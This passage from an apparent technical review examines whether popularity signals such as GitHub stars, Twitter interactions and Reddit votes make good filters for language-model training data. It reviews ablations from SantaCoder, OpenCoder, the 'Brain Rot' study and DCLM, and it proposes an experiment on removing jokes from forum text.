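If two of 200 attempts work, pass@1 is 1 percent and pass@100 is 75 percent. Pass@1 measures how reliably the model solves the problem, while pass@100 is closer to a measure of whether it can solve it at all.

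| Test | Language | Pass@1, all code | Pass@1, 5+ stars | Pass@100, all code | Pass@100, 5+ stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Java | 10% | 8% | 35% | 30% |
| HumanEval | JavaScript | 12% | 8% | 33% | 30% |
| HumanEval | Python | 12% | 10% | 36% | 31% |
| MBPP | Java | 23% | 18% | 54% | 49% |
| MBPP | JavaScript | 25% | 19% | 64% | 59% |
| MBPP | Python | 27% | 24% | 67% | 63% |

The model trained on starred code did worse in every row, and the researchers reported that its pass@100 was 3 to 6 points lower. It was also worse at filling in a missing line of code. In Java, for example, its accuracy was 54 percent, compared with 64 percent for the other model.

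Ben Allal and colleagues acknowledge that the drop might be due to the smaller amount of data, since the filter removed most of it. But they argue that data quality must be partly responsible, because the two models' HumanEval scores separated early in training.

The first half of this reply is convincing. A smaller dataset does harm mainly because the model repeats data, which happens only after a full pass through the dataset. At three or four bytes per token, 83 gigabytes is 21 to 28 billion tokens, so the model trained on the starred code four to six times. The first repeat came about a fifth of the way through training, so a gap that appeared before then must have another cause.

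Low quality may not be the cause, though. Starred files could be better individually but cover too narrow a range of problems to be the only training data. The researchers don't report a model trained on a random 83-gigabyte sample, which would have measured the effect of size directly.

*OpenCoder* (2024) describes a repeat of the experiment with two 1.5-billion-parameter models and the same threshold of 5 stars. The model trained on unfiltered code again performed better. The developers assume that the starred code was better but less diverse, and they found that the filter considerably changed the mix of code. They also note that filtering by stars can lower the training loss, presumably because more uniform code is easier to predict. Comparing only the training losses could therefore lead a developer to choose the worse dataset, so both models need testing on the same held-out material.

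In *SantaCoder*, the model trained on starred code did better than the model trained on all the code at one task, describing Python functions in words. It scored 18.04 against 17.67 on BLEU, which measures overlap with the original descriptions. Ben Allal and colleagues attribute this to Python's larger share of the starred code, 32 percent compared with 28 percent before filtering. Popular projects may also have better documentation. Training another model on a random sample with the same mix of languages as the starred code would have separated these explanations.

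Soldaini and colleagues got better results for the Dolma collection after adding a set of rules that excluded projects with few or no stars, but the star rule may have contributed nothing to the improvement. The same set also excluded files with too few or too many comments, and in *SantaCoder* a comment rule helped slightly without any star rule.

Developers still use star thresholds. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes collecting code changes and bug reports from projects with more than 10 stars. A threshold may make more sense there, since a project that nobody uses has few bug reports.

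### Popular posts on Twitter

In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested popularity as a filter, using a collection of posts from Twitter (now X). They measured popularity by counting a post's likes, reposts, replies and quotes. One set held posts of under 30 tokens with more than 500 of these interactions, and the other held posts of over 100 tokens with none. Each set had about 1.2 million tokens.

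The researchers took four models already tuned as assistants and continued pretraining them on mixtures of the two sets. They then trained each model on 5,000 examples of instructions and responses to restore its ability to follow instructions. As the share of short, popular posts rose, Llama 3 8B became less accurate on school science questions answered with step-by-step reasoning, and it scored lower on finding and using information in long texts.

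| Share of short, popular posts | Science questions | Long texts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.1 | 89.7 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 |

The other models' accuracy on the science questions fell by 3.9 to 6.7 points between the two extremes, compared with 14.9 points for Llama.

These comparisons are between two unusual kinds of post. A Llama model trained on the same instruction examples but no posts scored 77.2 on the science questions, so even the long, ignored posts did some harm. The researchers later added two more controls of the same size, one of random posts and one of ordinary web pages.

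| Text used for continual pretraining | Science questions | Long texts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 |
| Long posts with no interactions | 72.1 | 89.7 |
| Random posts | 66.8 | 76.4 |
| Ordinary web pages | 66.6 | 90.3 |
| Short, popular posts | 57.2 | 71.0 |

Training on the short, popular posts lowered scores on the science questions by 9.6 points compared with training on random posts, rather than by 14.9. Ordinary web pages lowered scores on that test as much as random posts did, so roughly half of the 20-point fall from 77.2 happens when this model trains on almost any raw web text. When models had to answer similar questions without reasoning first, accuracy was nearly the same after training on random posts (42.3 percent) as after training on short, popular ones (41.6 percent).

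Because the popular posts were also short, Xing and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama, selecting posts by length alone and then by popularity alone.

| How the researchers chose the two sets | Fall in science score | Fall in long-text score | Rise in risk score for harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length alone | 10.0 | 16.9 | 28.6 |
| Popularity alone | 16.6 | 13.7 | 6.4 |
| Both | 14.9 | 18.7 | 20.8 |

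Popularity mattered more than length for reasoning, but less for the other two measures. Length and popularity were only weakly related in this collection, so length probably doesn't explain the effect of popularity on reasoning. But popular posts may also differ from ignored ones in subject, author and tone. For example, the average negative sentiment score was three times as high in the short, popular set as in the long, ignored one.

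A cleaner design would compare four sets of posts: short and popular, short and ignored, long and popular, and long and ignored. But long, popular posts are scarce. In this collection, 1.3 percent of posts had more than 100 tokens and 2.8 percent had more than 500 interactions. If length and popularity were unrelated, fewer than 400 posts in a million would exceed both thresholds, and together they would contain about 40,000 tokens.

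Much of the drop in reasoning scores came from models answering without reasoning first. After training on the short, popular posts, Llama got 501 of 1,172 science questions wrong, and about three quarters of those wrong answers came without any reasoning. After training on posts that were merely short, 30 percent of its wrong answers did. The model may still have known many of the answers, so the drop is poor evidence about how popular posts affect its knowledge.

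The results also depend heavily on the training settings. Using a tenth of the usual learning rate, which makes each training step smaller, shrank the gap in the long-text score from 18.7 to 4.3 points. The training data was also only 1.2 million tokens, compared with 118 billion in each *SantaCoder* run. In pretraining, popular posts would be a small part of the mixture, and the model would not yet have any assistant behavior to lose. Xing and colleagues say they did not set out to imitate pretraining from scratch. Their results are more relevant to a developer who updates a finished model with recent posts.

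### Filtering too hard

Filtering too strictly can make a model worse, even when the signal is useful. In the 2021 experiment with GPT-3's filtering rule, Gao trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on 40 gigabytes of text each, starting with more raw text when the filter was stricter to keep the amount of training text the same. Average accuracy on 13 tests rose with mild filtering, then fell as the filter became stricter. On almost every test, the strictest filter was not the best. The error bars account only for the choice of test questions, not for differences between training runs.

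Gao explains the decline by Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. Suppose a text's score is the sum of its true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed around zero with variances $\sigma_q^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$. The expected quality of a text with score $s$ is then

$$\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}\,s$$

If quality and random error have equal variances, a text that scores 2 has an expected quality of only 1, so a strict filter improves quality by half as much as the scores indicate. The average quality of the remaining text still rises in this model as the filter gets stricter, so random error can explain disappointing gains but not a decline. A loss of variety can explain a decline, and Gao found such a loss in the most strictly filtered text.

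The best cut-off varies from one filter to another. When Li and colleagues kept the top 10 percent of pages by their classifier's rating, the average score was 41.0, compared with 39.8 for the top 15 percent and 38.7 for the top 20 percent. For code, developers have chosen milder filters. *Seed-Coder* (2025) used a model to read and rate files, then removed only the worst tenth to keep the data varied. In tests for *Step 3.5 Flash*, accepting files that broke up to six rules worked better than requiring perfect files or accepting everything.

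The choice of test also affects how good a filter looks. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* compares web text chosen by DCLM's classifier with a random sample and with text chosen for variety, adding the same code to each. Keeping the classifier's top 40 percent raised average accuracy on general tests from 48.8 to 50.5 percent. On code, the classifier's selection improved on the random sample by only 0.002 bits per byte, compared with 0.008 for the text chosen for variety.

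Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested whether filtering is necessary when computing power is plentiful. They applied five filters of different strictness to 670 million tokens of raw web crawl and trained models of several sizes for as long as training kept improving them. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better when trained on the unfiltered text than on any of the five filtered versions. The experiment shows what to do with a fixed supply of text when training can continue for a very long time. The amount of text differed between versions, since the strictest filter left only 2.1 percent, about 14 million tokens.

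No current developer has enough compute for training on the whole unfiltered web to work better than training on a filtered version. Mohri and colleagues estimate that, for a crawl of 240 trillion tokens, this would take around $10^{30}$ operations, about 2,000 times their figure for the largest existing training runs.

They mainly measured how well models predict other texts, but also tested them on common benchmarks, including one of school science questions. They expect false text to be an exception to their result, because a model that reads often enough that the capital of France is Copenhagen will learn it. As a brief check, they had a language model examine crawled pages related to exam questions in four subjects. Pages supporting the correct answer outnumbered pages contradicting it by at least 12 to 1. This is reassuring about facts that appear in exams on astronomy or genetics,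 but less so about popular misconceptions, such as the idea that glass flows.

### When popularity marks good text

The effect of DCLM's classifier depended heavily on where on Reddit the votes came from. Li and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models with the same settings and got an average score of 38.3 without a classifier. The score fell to 34.7 with a classifier trained to find pages like those in an open replica of WebText, which consists of links that Reddit users upvoted. It rose to 41.0 with a classifier trained on top-voted answers from the subreddit r/ExplainLikeImFive and on assistant responses.

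The assistant responses may account for much of the gain. But votes could plausibly work better in that subreddit because people go there for explanations, so a clear explanation is a good way to win votes, and because most of the tests that developers use consist of questions. By contrast, a vote for a link can mean that the page was useful, outrageous or funny. On Twitter, a post can get 500 interactions by provoking an argument in one sentence. A GitHub star usually applies to a whole project, and someone may give one to bookmark a tool without reading the code.

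How a developer uses the votes also matters. The classifier learned from popular answers and then selected from billions of pages, most of which had no votes. A star threshold, by contrast, discards every project that few people have noticed, including well-written ones.

A developer could therefore test each type of forum separately. For advice forums, they could train one model on the top-voted half of the posts and another on a random half with the same mix of lengths and subjects. Repeating this comparison for joke forums and news forums would show where votes should count at all.

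*Organize the Web* (2025) mentions a way to rank sites without using popularity. Researchers divided a crawl into almost 10,000 sites and measured how well 90 existing models predicted each site's text. A site ranks highly for a benchmark if the models that predict its text well also tend to score well on that benchmark. The ranking requires no new training runs, but the method only finds text that helps with what the benchmark covers.

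None of these ablations tested a site's reputation for accuracy. A list in *CRED-1*, by Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), could be a starting point. It classes 2,672 sites as fake, unreliable, mixed, conspiracy or satire, and gives each a credibility score based partly on its age, its popularity and how often fact-checkers have examined it. They built the list for browser extensions that warn readers, and it covers so few sites that removing them from a whole crawl might not change a model measurably. An ablation would therefore need a collection in which these sites supply a larger share of the text. It would also need a control that removes random text on the same subjects, because earlier evidence cited in *Register Always Matters* (2025) indicates that filtering by web address biases the text that remains.

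### A test for jokes and earnest errors

None of these experiments separated jokes from sincere posts, used authors' histories, or checked whether a model repeated false claims from its training text. The code tests come closest to testing correctness, but a program can work, and so pass them, even if it skips a security check. The science questions given to Llama have correct answers, but they weren't chosen to match anything in the posts.

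A developer could fill this gap with forum text, where jokes are common enough to matter. Four datasets of equal size would be enough to start with:

1. A random sample of the forum posts.
2. A sample without the posts that metadata identifies as jokes.
3. A sample without an equal number of other posts, matched to the jokes by length and forum.
4. A sample in which the identified jokes have a weight of 0.2.

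Training five models with 1.4 billion parameters on each would take about 4,800 processor hours at DCLM's settings, less than one of its largest runs. The developer could then compare the probabilities that the models give to true and false answers on two sets of questions, one about false claims from the jokes and one about misconceptions that sincere users repeat in the same forums. The developer could also use general tests and a test of recognising satire to check whether the filter had weakened other abilities.

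If the metadata works, the models trained without the jokes should favour fewer of the jokes' false claims than the models trained on the matched sample. There is no similar reason to expect improvement on the sincere misconceptions, and results there could get slightly worse, because removing jokes gives every remaining post a larger share of the training text.
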